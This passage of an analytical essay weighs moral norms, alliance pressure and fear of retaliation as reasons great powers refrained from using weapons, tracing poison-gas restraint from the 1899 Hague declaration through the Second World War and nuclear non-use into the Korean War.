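# Why great powers hold back: ethics, alliances or calculation, from poison gas to frontier AI

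## Three explanations of restraint and how to tell them apart

States have often declined to use or build weapons within their reach. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War left their stocks of poison gas almost untouched, and no government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, according to the researcher Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Scholars offer three main explanations for such restraint. The states may have obeyed a moral rule, a stronger ally on which they depended may have forbidden the weapon, or they may have feared retaliation. The reason also matters for artificial intelligence, which Maas had in mind, because a government or company that holds back out of fear will behave differently from one that holds back out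 of conviction.

An unused weapon leaves no trace of why it wasn't used. An attack produces orders, witnesses and damage, and a historian can work back from them. When a gas shell stays in its depot, the outward record looks the same whether the general thought gas was wicked, feared retaliation, wanted to please an ally or expected the wind to blow the gas back. The economist Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, called the absence of nuclear war the most spectacular event of the previous half century. The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, observes that scholars have read millions of pages of documents on the First World War and still disagree about its causes, and he thinks it is even harder to explain why a war never happened.

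Weapons that nobody built are even less well documented. Maas points out that they tend to end up as footnotes and that later observers readily conclude they were never viable. States therefore probably hold back more often than the known cases suggest, but the thin record also makes it easy to credit a state with giving up a weapon it never wanted.

### What counts as restraint

An actor shows restraint when it could have built or used a weapon, stood to gain from doing so, and held back. A state with nuclear latency, meaning it could quickly build a nuclear weapon but hasn't, meets the first condition, while a state with no reactors or physicists doesn't, even if it advocates peace. The second condition excludes weapons that no sensible commander would have wanted.

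This definition leaves the motive open. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower one in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases where an actor passed up substantial value because of downsides that would not directly affect it, such as harm to strangers. That suits a study of ethics, but it excludes states that hold back for fear of a counter-strike, so it cannot be the starting point for comparing ethics with fear. The group's wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, requires only a large apparent incentive and a failure to act on it, which is close to the three conditions.

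### The explanations and their rival

The norm explanation is that an actor held back because it, or those whose good opinion it needed, thought the act wrong. The political scientist Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right and wrong. She is the best-known advocate of this explanation for nuclear weapons. She argues that the non-use of the bomb since 1945 cannot be understood without moral inhibition, but not that moral inhibition explains all or even most of it, as her critics sometimes suggest.

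The patron explanation is that a client held back because its patron required it. A patron is a state or other backer that supplies protection, arms, money or technology, and a client is the actor that relies on it. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes the gentle version, in which a weak state accepts a security guarantee, a nuclear power's promise to defend it, instead of having its own bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from the West German case that a guarantee may not be enough and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon the client. This harsher version is worth taking seriously because, as Miller (2016) reports from Gerzhoy's work in *Article Review 50*, twelve of the twenty-seven clients of the United States explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

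The patron explanation mainly concerns client states, because the United States and the Soviet Union depended on nobody who could have forbidden them a weapon. The great powers did the forbidding. Gavin traces American pressure of this kind on France, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and suggests that Washington acted less from moral concern than from a wish to keep its own freedom to intervene abroad, which other countries' bombs would limit. Allies can still influence a great power. When the British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington in 1950 to plead against using atomic bombs in Korea, he had no protection to withdraw, but the Americans cared about his opinion, so his visit bears on the norm explanation.

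The calculation explanation is that the actor held back because expected retaliation, escalation or poor military value outweighed the gain. Escalation is a step by one side that widens or intensifies a conflict and may provoke a larger step by the other. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) draws on the strategic literature to define deterrence as dissuading an adversary from something it would otherwise want to do by threatening unacceptable consequences. *Deterrence, Norms, and the Uncomfortable Realities of a New Nuclear Age* (Brown, 2020) argues that Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike, and that leaders will use the weapons when they see one. Brown accepts that a taboo exists but treats it as one more disadvantage for leaders to weigh.

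Each of these explanations has to beat a simpler one, that the weapon was not worth using even if nobody objected or hit back. This baseline is hard to apply because a weapon's usefulness depends on the task. Brown cites a military estimate that the bombing campaign against North Vietnam would have needed about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year to reach its goals. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two presidents during that war, thought fairly small nuclear weapons could be decisive against a few kinds of target, such as ports, bridges and airfields. Price and Tannenwald reject the baseline for gas because military establishments assessed the weapon favourably on many occasions. Those assessments show that some officers saw a use for gas, but not that the gain was large.

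### Adding up the costs

A simple inequality puts the explanations side by side. An actor holds back when

*G* − *R* − *P* − *N* < 0

- *G* is the gain the actor expects from using or building the weapon, compared with its best alternative and after allowing for military drawbacks such as cost, bad weather or a shortage of targets.
- *R* is expected retaliation: the harm that the target or its friends would do in reply, including through escalation, weighted by how likely that is.
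- *P* is the expected patron penalty, meaning the loss of protection, arms or money, again weighted by its likelihood. For a great power it is zero.
- *N* is the moral and reputational cost, made up of the actor's own reluctance and the price of other people's disapproval.

On the baseline, *G* is zero or less, and the other terms have no work to do.

Suppose the gain is 10, retaliation 6, the patron penalty 3 and the norm cost 2. The costs come to 11, so the total is −1 and the actor holds back. Without retaliation the total would be 5, without the patron penalty 2, and without the norm cost 1, so removing any one cost would reverse the choice. Historians of ethics, alliances and deterrence can each truthfully say that their cause made the difference, even though the norm cost is only a third the size of the retaliation cost.

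If the gain falls to 4 and the costs stay the same, the total is −7. It would be −1 without retaliation, −4 without the patron and −5 without the norm, so the actor holds back every time. This restraint is overdetermined, meaning that there is more cause than the result needs. Retaliation alone would have been enough, and so would the patron and the norm together. A critic could dismiss each cause in turn by showing that the actor would have held back without it, and end up with no explanation for the restraint. Cases where the temptation was strong are therefore better evidence than the many where it was weak.

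The arithmetic treats the costs as separate, and Price and Tannenwald give good reasons to doubt that. They suggest that governments would not have dreaded gas attacks on their cities more than fire-bombing unless something had already marked gas as a special kind of weapon. Armies were also poorly prepared for gas warfare in the Second World War, partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. If so, a norm can lower *G* and raise *R* before *N* is counted. Suppose, in the second example, that without the norm the army would have trained with the weapon, making the gain 8, and would have feared the reply less, making retaliation 4. With the patron penalty still at 3, the total is now 1 and the actor goes ahead, so the norm decided the outcome even though it had seemed to make no difference.

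Tannenwald noted in 2005 that theorists of self-interest can also fit a taboo into their account fairly easily, by treating it as a sensible convention about weapons against which there is no defence. Moral reasons do not always favour restraint. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, from a University of California institute, describes the case of a small, precise nuclear weapon that might kill fewer people than conventional fighting, so that reducing harm would be an argument for using it.

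The inequality also treats the actor as a single decision-maker. Sagan's account of nuclear decisions emphasizes domestic politics, in which laboratories, armed services and politicians push for or against a weapon for their own reasons. A leader who worries about an election is still weighing losses, but they are the leader's own and may differ from the country's.

### When the option never reaches the list

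A taboo is a norm so strong that it rules out an act before anyone weighs the gains and losses. Writing it into the inequality as a very large *N* would misrepresent it, because the size of *N* matters only if someone does the sum. Under a taboo, no one considers the option, so raising the gain from 4 to 10, or to 100, makes no difference. Schelling describes this attitude to nuclear weapons as an axiom that made analysis "as unnecessary as it was futile".

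In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, described some imaginary weapons to State Department planners. By his account, which Tannenwald retells, the weapons would use a small nuclear explosion to throw metal at a target, so that the effects there would be purely conventional. In another version the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed all of them. Cohen was an enthusiast for nuclear weapons and had a grievance, so his account may be unfair to the planners. His examples are still interesting because he had removed the usual military objections one at a time, and the planners opposed the weapons anyway.

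T. V. Paul (2010) argues in *Taboo or tradition?* that "taboo" is too strong a word. A real taboo would forbid even discussing the act, whereas nuclear states keep war plans that call for nuclear use and have considered it in several crises. Paul prefers "tradition". In this account, the horror of nuclear weapons means that using them would damage a state's reputation, so leaders deter themselves, but they may stop doing so if circumstances change. In the terms of the inequality, Paul's *N* is real but finite, and a large enough gain would outweigh it. Tannenwald partly agrees about the early years, saying that the norm then lacked the unthinking quality of a taboo and acquired it only gradually.

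### Three tests

The explanations predict different behaviour when one of the penalties for abandoning restraint disappears. This happens when the target cannot retaliate, the patron loses its leverage, or nobody is watching. The table shows what an actor would do in each situation if only one explanation applied and abandoning restraint brought a real gain. It splits the norm explanation in two because an actor that has internalised a norm follows it from conviction or habit, even when nobody is watching and breaking it would go unpunished.

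| Why the actor holds back | Target cannot retaliate | Patron loses leverage | Nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised norm | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| Fear of others' disapproval | Holds back | Holds back | Acts |
| Patron | Holds back | Acts | Acts, if the patron cannot find out |
| Calculation | Acts, unless escalation or poor military value still weighs more | Holds back | Acts, if retaliation depends on knowing who did it |
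| Weapon not useful (baseline) | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

The top and bottom rows are identical because an actor with deep convictions and an actor with a useless weapon pass all three tests in the same way. We can tell them apart when a new design or a desperate battle raises the gain from using the weapon, because the convinced actor still refuses while the other changes its mind.

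In practice, none of the tests fully separates the explanations. Tannenwald lists wars in which a nuclear power did not use its nuclear weapons against an enemy that could not retaliate with them, among them Vietnam, the Falklands, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the Gulf War of 1991. These cases are strong evidence against nuclear deterrence as a full explanation, but weaker evidence against calculation in general, since American officials in the Vietnam War also feared that China would enter the fighting.

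A patron's departure is even harder to interpret. It ends the patron's protection, which makes a weapon more valuable to the client, and it also removes the penalty for building one. A client that then starts a nuclear programme may be doing so because the prohibition is gone or because it is frightened. A better comparison is between clients that face similar dangers and similar threats from the patron but depend on it to different degrees, because Gerzhoy expects the threats to work only to the extent that the client depends on the patron militarily.

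Tannenwald sees little reason to think that President Nixon would have refrained from using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have done so secretly, as he did when he bombed Cambodia. She infers this from his character and other conduct, and no document settles the question. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide and a laboratory is easier, so we can learn more from secrecy about decisions to build weapons than about decisions to use them.

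### What counts as evidence

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find and among the weakest. Sagan warns that decision makers have a "vested interest" in explaining that their choices served the nation, and the distortion can run in any direction. In 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. Schelling reads this as exhortation, an attempt to make the weapons seem ordinary. In 1997 Robert McNamara, defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision against using nuclear weapons there. He said that he and his colleagues had thought their use militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. His account would help Tannenwald's argument, but she finds his denial of outside pressure implausible. The surveys Brown cites, in which majorities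 of Americans endorse nuclear strikes, have a related weakness, because the respondents will never have to give the order.

Private records are better evidence, particularly when they show an official complaining about a norm. Tannenwald searches them for the reasoning officials used. If only material considerations mattered, officials should have discussed escalation, targets and stocks of bombs, but not right and wrong. If a norm mattered too, they should have either treated it as an obstacle to work around or simply judged the act wrong. Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". He had no reason to invent an obstacle to a policy he wanted, so his complaint is better evidence of the norm than praise from people who admired it. Silence in the files is harder to interpret. Officials may not mention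 a weapon because they find using it unthinkable, or because they never thought it useful.

Behaviour can also contradict what governments say. Schelling points out that the Soviet Union in the 1960s officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet spent heavily on aircraft that would matter only in a non-nuclear war. But explaining behaviour after the fact is open to hindsight. Sagan describes scholars who start from a state's decision to do without nuclear weapons and search backwards for the fall in threat that "must" have caused it, which they will generally find if they have enough history to search. The remedy is to set out what each explanation predicts before looking at the case.

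The last test is how governments react when a state breaks the rule. If governments with nothing at stake condemn the violator and accept some harm to themselves to punish it, and the violator denies the act or makes excuses, a norm was restraining states. If only the threatened states respond, and others start buying the weapon, the main restraint was probably fear or the weapon's uselessness. Nobody has been able to apply this test to nuclear weapons since 1945, because no state has used them in war. Schelling considered what would have followed if Truman had used them in Korea or Nixon in Vietnam, and could not decide whether renewed horror would have strengthened the prohibition or states would have found that the bombs worked rather well.

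## Poison gas from the 1899 ban to the end of the Second World War

Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had built one, but used gas on a huge scale in 1915. They later banned it again and mostly did not use it in the Second World War, even though they burned whole cities. Many officials debated gas in writing during that war, so historians can compare each explanation for restraint with the reasons officials gave in private.

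### From The Hague to Ypres

In July 1899, at the Hague peace conference, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Price and Tannenwald think the delegates accepted this largely because they expected little to come of it. The declaration bound signatories only in wars with one another, and only until a state outside the agreement joined either side (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The Dutch treaty record, Tractatenblad's *Verklaring houdende verbod tot beziging van projectielen* (1966), lists Germany, France and Italy among the states that ratified it in September 1900. Britain joined in August 1907, according to the British foreign ministry's (FCDO) treaty archive.

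On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the French lines. Germany could argue that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, not cylinders, and its defenders added that gas was no crueller than tearing men apart with artillery. The Allies soon used gas too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chemical Weapons in the 21st Century* (2026), a popular summary, puts the first release at 150 tons and the war's total at about 1.3 million gas casualties, including about 100,000 people who died soon after exposure.

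In the first serious test of the moral rule, neither the rule nor the prospect of retaliation stopped Germany from using gas, even though France and Britain were industrial powers that could make chlorine too. German commanders may have expected to stay ahead because, as Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* points out, Germany had the most advanced chemical industry in the world.

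### The Geneva Protocol

Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or possess poison gas, but the victors were slow to bind themselves. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that when Britain raised the subject at the new League of Nations in 1920, a commission of military officers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other methods, provided that armies used it only against soldiers. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts likewise wanted to ban gas attacks on cities and allow them on troops. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, overrode the experts and won a ban on any first use. The resulting treaty never took effect because France disliked its submarine clauses and refused to ratify it.

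Richard Price traces the history of the gas taboo in his chapter with Tannenwald and at greater length in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He thinks the outcome owed much to accident. Chemical firms and gas-warfare departments in America and Britain wanted tariffs and budgets, so they spread lurid forecasts of future gas attacks. Nobody contradicted them, because the opponents of gas were telling the same stories. The campaign backfired when frightened publics demanded a ban. Diplomats could then present each new ban as a restatement of the last one, and Price doubts they would have agreed on any of the later bans without the Hague declaration.

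The final step came in 1925, at a League conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas, and states without a chemical industry objected that they would be unable to answer an attack by states that had one. Italy's General de Marinis argued that a ban on trade made little sense without a ban on use. The delegates adapted the Washington text, added bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence, and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June. The text uses humanitarian language, but the argument for extending the ban from exports to use was largely about military inequality.

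The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of gas but leaves states free to make and store it. Its parties bound themselves only "as between themselves", so at the time a state could gas a non-party, a colonial population or a rebel force without breaking its promise. If one party broke the agreement, its victim could reply in kind. Many governments made this explicit when they ratified, including the Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list of parties and reservations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geneva Protocol* describes it as a no-first-use agreement with no means of verification. By 1939 every great power except the United States and Japan had ratified it.

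These terms make it hard to tell why a government did not use gas. One that stored gas shells but never fired them first was both keeping its word and deterring its enemy.

### Ethiopia and China

Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, which Ethiopia joined in the year of the invasion, so the ban applied in full. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Judged by how other states treated the violator, the norm was weak. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but its members added no penalty for the gas, and they lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

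Price compares Italy's justification for using gas with Germany's in 1915. Germany had defended gas as no worse than other weapons. Italy said instead that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, which suggests that the German argument had become harder to make in public. In Price's account, the taboo on gas developed within a European idea of civilised warfare, so it protected industrial states from one another while leaving others exposed.

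Japan used gas in China, whose armies also could not retaliate in kind. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. American leaders blamed local commanders for the attacks, and American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) gives the same account, but the Japanese historians Yoshiaki Yoshimi and Seiya Matsuno later published orders in which the high command authorised the use of gas. Japanese forces made no comparable use of it against the Americans, and this selective use shows that they had not internalised a norm against gas.

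That leaves two possible reasons for the difference. The Japanese and Italians may have spared enemies who could retaliate, or enemies they considered civilised. The war between Germany and the Soviet Union lets us distinguish these explanations. German leaders regarded the Soviet population as racially inferior and ignored most of the laws of war on that front, yet the German army did not use gas there, apart from isolated and disputed incidents. The Soviet Union also had gas, and in May 1942 Churchill publicly warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany gassed the Russians. Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint far better than respect for a fellow civilised state.

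### Pledges and threats

British leaders began the war with a policy of retaliation only. Churchill wrote in a September 1940 minute, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply", which the Air Staff quoted to the War Cabinet's planners in *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes British archive papers in which staff officers doubted, as early as April 1940, that the policy would survive once "the gloves are really off". The papers also show a willingness to gas German troops if they landed in Britain. The Germans never landed, so British leaders did not have to choose between the policy and the country's survival.

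The Senate had not ratified the Protocol, so no treaty barred the United States from using gas first. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, proposed a public promise to respect the ban anyway. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected in a memo that a promise would start a moral debate, delay production and look weak. He thought fear of American retaliation was the only deterrent and wanted the government to keep quiet. His memo is one of the clearest statements of the calculation explanation in the files.

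In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" over its gas attacks in China (Roosevelt 1942, *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*). A year later he declared that the United States would never use gas unless its enemies used it first. In the same statement he threatened any Axis power that used gas with full and swift retaliation, according to *Gas Warfare*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported that Berlin radio denied that Germany planned to use gas and accused the Allies of looking for an excuse to use weapons "barred by international agreements".

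Roosevelt's June 1943 threat to retaliate fits the deterrence explanation. His pledge not to use gas first is harder to explain that way, because he gave up a legal option, against his war secretary's earlier advice, and got nothing in return. The pledge supports the norm explanation, though its effect inside the government is easier to trace than Roosevelt's motive. American Heritage reports that some planners never seriously considered using gas first because they knew the president's view. About 75 per cent of Americans opposed first use at the time.

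In December 1943, after the costly battle for the Pacific island of Tarawa, General William Porter, chief of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, argued that gas would shorten the war and that Japan could not retaliate. General Thomas Handy of the army's Operations Division rejected the proposal because Germany might respond with gas in Europe, where the Allies were about to land on defended beaches. He gave no moral reason. An army chemical-warfare expert later estimated that German gas could have delayed the landings by six months, which suggests that Handy's fear was reasonable.

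A dispute in the following months gives some support to the idea that norms and deterrence work together. General Eisenhower planned to use white phosphorus in the invasion of France. The British chiefs thought it was legal for making smoke or starting fires but perhaps illegal as a weapon against soldiers, and they worried that illegal use might provoke German gas attacks. They did not have this worry about high explosive, which killed far more people, so the ban had helped determine what would count as provocation. Eisenhower went ahead, and Germany did not respond with gas.

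### Churchill's cold calculation

In June 1944 Germany began attacking Britain with V-1 flying bombs, which killed about 2,700 people in the first weeks. On 6 July Churchill asked his military advisers to have sensible people, not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", study whether using gas would benefit Britain. He called moral objections absurd because everyone had used gas in the previous war, and compared changing views on weapons to changing lengths of women's skirts. He wanted to use gas only if the situation was life or death for Britain, or if it would shorten the war by a year.

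The staff reported on 26 July that they expected gas attacks to divert aircraft from the more effective bombing of German industry and cities without being decisive. They also expected Germany to retaliate against Britain, elsewhere in Europe and perhaps against prisoners of war. Churchill replied on 29 July that he was not convinced, but he gave way, grumbling that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

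In *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013), Julian Lewis, a British member of parliament who has studied the files, stresses that the report rested entirely on military grounds. The report is good evidence for calculation, especially for the view that gas was a poor use of bombers. But Churchill had told the staff to leave morality out, so its absence from their report cannot show that they were indifferent to it. An officer who thought gas wicked had to find a military argument against it. Churchill's complaint about parsons shows that he believed he faced moral opposition, much as Dulles's 1953 complaint about the nuclear taboo shows that Dulles did.

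R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence, sat on the committee that dealt with the German rockets. *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* (Jones and Lewis, 1987) gives an account, missing from the staff paper, of its meeting on 18 July, when Churchill suggested threatening Germany with gas to prevent attacks by the new V-2. Several members spoke firmly against the idea and none in favour. Intelligence officers then believed that the V-2 might carry a warhead of three to seven tons and kill or injure up to 4,000 people at a time, but the real warhead weighed about one ton. The committee therefore rejected even a threat of gas while it expected a much more destructive weapon than the V-2 proved to be, although Jones and Lewis do not record its reasons.

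### Germany's nerve agents

German chemists had discovered tabun and sarin before the war. These nerve agents stop the body from switching off nerve signals and can kill within minutes, and the Allies had nothing like them. Popular accounts such as Daily Kos' *Chemical Warfare* say that Germany held them back because it assumed the Allies had them too. The best-known version comes from Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at IG Farben, who said after the war that he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably knew how to make tabun, since the underlying chemistry had appeared in open journals. Ambros was a defendant at Nuremberg and had reasons to shape his account, and no German order or minute from the time settles why Hitler refrained.

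If Ambros told the truth, fear of Allied nerve agents that did not exist deterred Germany. The mistake may not have mattered much, because Allied retaliation with older agents such as mustard gas would still have been terrible. Britain and the United States together made about 175,000 tons of these agents, against Germany's 70,000, and by 1944 their bombers could reach almost any German city.

Hitler had himself been gassed in 1918, and some historians suggest that the memory made him reluctant to use gas in war. Moral revulsion is not a plausible explanation, because his government was murdering millions of Jews with gas. Lewis points out that the Nazis gassed people who could not retaliate but did not use gas against armies that could. Germany is the clearest example in this history of a state holding back out of fear.

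### Japan after Germany's defeat

Before May 1945, the United States had to consider German retaliation when deciding whether to use gas against Japan. Price and Tannenwald therefore oversimplify when they cite the Pacific war as a case in which it faced no threat of retaliation and still did not use gas. Handy refused because of Germany, and a later refusal seems to have had the same reason. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas before the landing on Okinawa in the spring of 1945, and recalled that the main obstacle was British fear that a desperate Germany would retaliate in Europe. This was alliance pressure of a kind, but in the opposite direction from the patron explanation, since Britain depended on the United States for arms and money.

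Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that obstacle. Japan had made about 7,500 tons of chemical agents and the United States about 135,000, and Japan lacked the air power to use its stock against American troops outside its home islands. Marshall raised gas again at a meeting with Stimson on 29 May, proposing to drench pockets of resistance, possibly with mustard gas. He said gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. General MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use any kind of gas at once. In June the Operations Division argued that gas would save American lives and that education could overcome public "prejudice" against it. Public support for using gas had risen to almost 40 per cent. The planners still expected some Japanese retaliation, mostly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea.

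Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied to Marshall on 20 June, reminding him that Roosevelt, who had died in April, had ruled out first use. A year earlier Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would violate "every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". The documents here favour the norm explanation. Retaliation had become a minor worry, generals wanted the weapon, and the objection that survives in writing came from Leahy, who had moral convictions against gas and cited Roosevelt's moral pledge.

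The United States still had other reasons to hold back, since its naval and air commanders did not rate gas highly. Admiral Ernest King, head of the navy, thought that no chemical matched high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound". The air force rejected a plan to spray mustard gas on Japanese rice fields because bombing other targets would bring quicker results. Marshall himself called gas useful but never necessary, and there is no sign in the record that he put the question to President Truman. American restraint under these new conditions lasted about three months and was never tested by the planned invasion, because Japan surrendered first, in August.

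### Submarines, bombers and gas

By 1939 governments had tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities as well as gas, regarding all three as barbaric. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why only the restriction on gas survived. He looked for the answer in military culture, the beliefs an armed service holds about how it ought to fight.

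| Method | Restriction by 1939 | What happened | What the services wanted, according to Legro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | The London Protocol of 1936 required submarines to put crews in safety first | Germany loosened the rule within weeks and had largely abandoned it within a year; Britain held to it longer | German submariners saw U-boats as commerce raiders; the Royal Navy believed in battleships and expected little from submarines |
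| Bombing cities | No treaty in force, but a League resolution in 1938 and public promises in September 1939 | Britain began bombing the Ruhr in May 1940, and each side was attacking the other's capital by that autumn | The RAF regarded bombing the enemy's homeland as its main task; the Luftwaffe trained chiefly to support the army |
| Gas | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Neither side used it in battle | The German army relied on rapid movement, which gas slows down; the British army thought of gas as a weapon for retaliation |

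The comparison weakens both the norm and the calculation explanations. The submarine rule was precise and, unlike the gas rule, contained no general reservation for retaliation, so an observer in 1939 who judged by the strength of the rules would not have expected the gas rule to be the one that held. States also feared retaliation in all three cases. Britain could expect Germany to bomb its cities in return, but it began its bombing campaign anyway because the RAF believed in bombing. Legro gives the gas prohibition some weight, but he attributes the outcomes mainly to what each military service had prepared for and valued.

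If the services judged gas correctly, their culture adds little to the simpler explanation that gas was not a useful weapon. Legro's account is therefore strongest where a service neglected gas although the situation favoured it, and the best candidate is Britain awaiting invasion in 1940. The American army fits less well. Its Chemical Warfare Service grew from about 500 army personnel in the mid-1930s to more than 60,000 employees in 1942, although some of them worked on incendiaries and flamethrowers. Heavy casualties changed the preferences of the army's most senior generals within months, and by 1945 they wanted to use gas against Japan.

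### A taboo or a weak weapon

Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, reply to Price and Legro that fear and poor battlefield value are enough to explain why states held back. Desch's *Culture Clash* accepts that cultural theories may usefully supplement realism, but not that they replace it. Price was among the scholars who answered him in Duffield, Farrell and colleagues. The military argument is that gas loses much of its effect against troops with masks, so a commander usually does more damage with the same weight of high explosive. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that conventional wounds in the First World War were ten to twelve times more likely to be fatal than gas injuries, and quotes the British official history's verdict that gas had made war uncomfortable "to no purpose". The ratio fits the Western Front better than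 the war as a whole, since Russian troops with poor masks died of gas in much larger numbers.

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a post on his military history blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux makes a related case against the explanation he learned at school, that armies gave up gas because of moral progress. He argues that the strongest modern armies fight by manoeuvre and precise firepower, and can do little with gas that they could not do better by other means. Weaker armies that fight from fixed positions may still find it useful, which fits its later use by Iraq and Syria.

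Price has two answers. First, if masks make gas the easiest of the new weapons to defend against, its military power cannot explain why it is especially feared. Second, states have often refrained from using gas when the enemy could not reply in kind, as in the Spanish Civil War and Korea. Price also includes Vietnam, but that case fits less well because American forces used tear gas and herbicides there. The United States holds that the Protocol does not cover these, as FAS notes. Vietnam shows restraint about lethal gas, but also how a government can keep a rule by interpreting it narrowly.

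The realist case is strongest for Germany, and for Italy and Japan, which used gas only against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. It explains less well why the United States held back in the summer of 1945, when American commanders had an overwhelming stock of gas, an enemy dug into caves and little fear of retaliation. Price argues that the norm had worked in Europe by leaving armies unprepared to use gas, but lack of preparation cannot explain American restraint either. Roosevelt's pledge and the doubts of the navy and air force both stood in the way, and the war ended before it was clear which would have given way first.

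## Why nuclear weapons were not used again, 1945 to 1973

American leaders were still undecided about using gas against Japan when they destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. No treaty covered the new weapon, and few officials thought it needed one. Stimson, the war secretary, wrote in 1947 that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other modern explosive. American aircraft had already burned much of urban Japan. Tannenwald reports that 80 per cent of Americans surveyed after the war approved of the atomic attacks. In 1950 the United States faced defeat in Korea but did not use the bomb.

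### The American lead

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, fear of retaliation was enough to explain why neither launched a nuclear attack on the other. Deterrence explains the earlier years less well, because the United States could have struck with little fear of a nuclear reply.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
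| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 to 1 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 to 1 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 to 1 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 8 to 1 |

The American totals up to 1960 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the 1962 total comes from a Pentagon fact sheet reported by The Washington Times (2010). The Soviet numbers are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table republished by the Indian disarmament group CNDP. Norris and Cochran (1997) explain in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* that such estimates are tentative because the Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces and American agencies disagreed about them.

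In 1950 the Soviet Union could hardly reach American territory with the few bombs it had. By 1962 the ratio of American to Soviet warheads mattered much less, since a small part of the Soviet stockpile could have killed millions of Americans. Throughout the period, the Soviet army was also large enough to threaten Western Europe, which American planners valued far more than Korea, so the calculation explanation doesn't depend on Soviet warheads alone.

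### Korea under Truman

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in late November a surprise Chinese offensive threatened the American-led forces with disaster. General MacArthur, their commander, was the most prominent officer to call for atomic weapons. Some weapons specialists in the Pentagon agreed. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' special weapons project, pressed each of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, but found them lukewarm.

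The Joint Chiefs gave military reasons for holding back. They wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. They also mentioned escalation and world opinion. The State Department worried more about world opinion. One of its officers warned in November 1950 that the world would react quite differently to atomic bombing than to conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical, because it saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

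On 30 November 1950 President Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. The claim was untrue, according to Pauly's *Containing the Atom* (2010), but it brought Attlee to Washington. Officials from poorer countries complained that Americans would use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans. As Schelling notes, everyone knew why Attlee had come, so ignoring him would have been publicly damaging. British leaders also feared a wider war that would leave Europe exposed, so Attlee's plea does not show that morality alone moved the allies.

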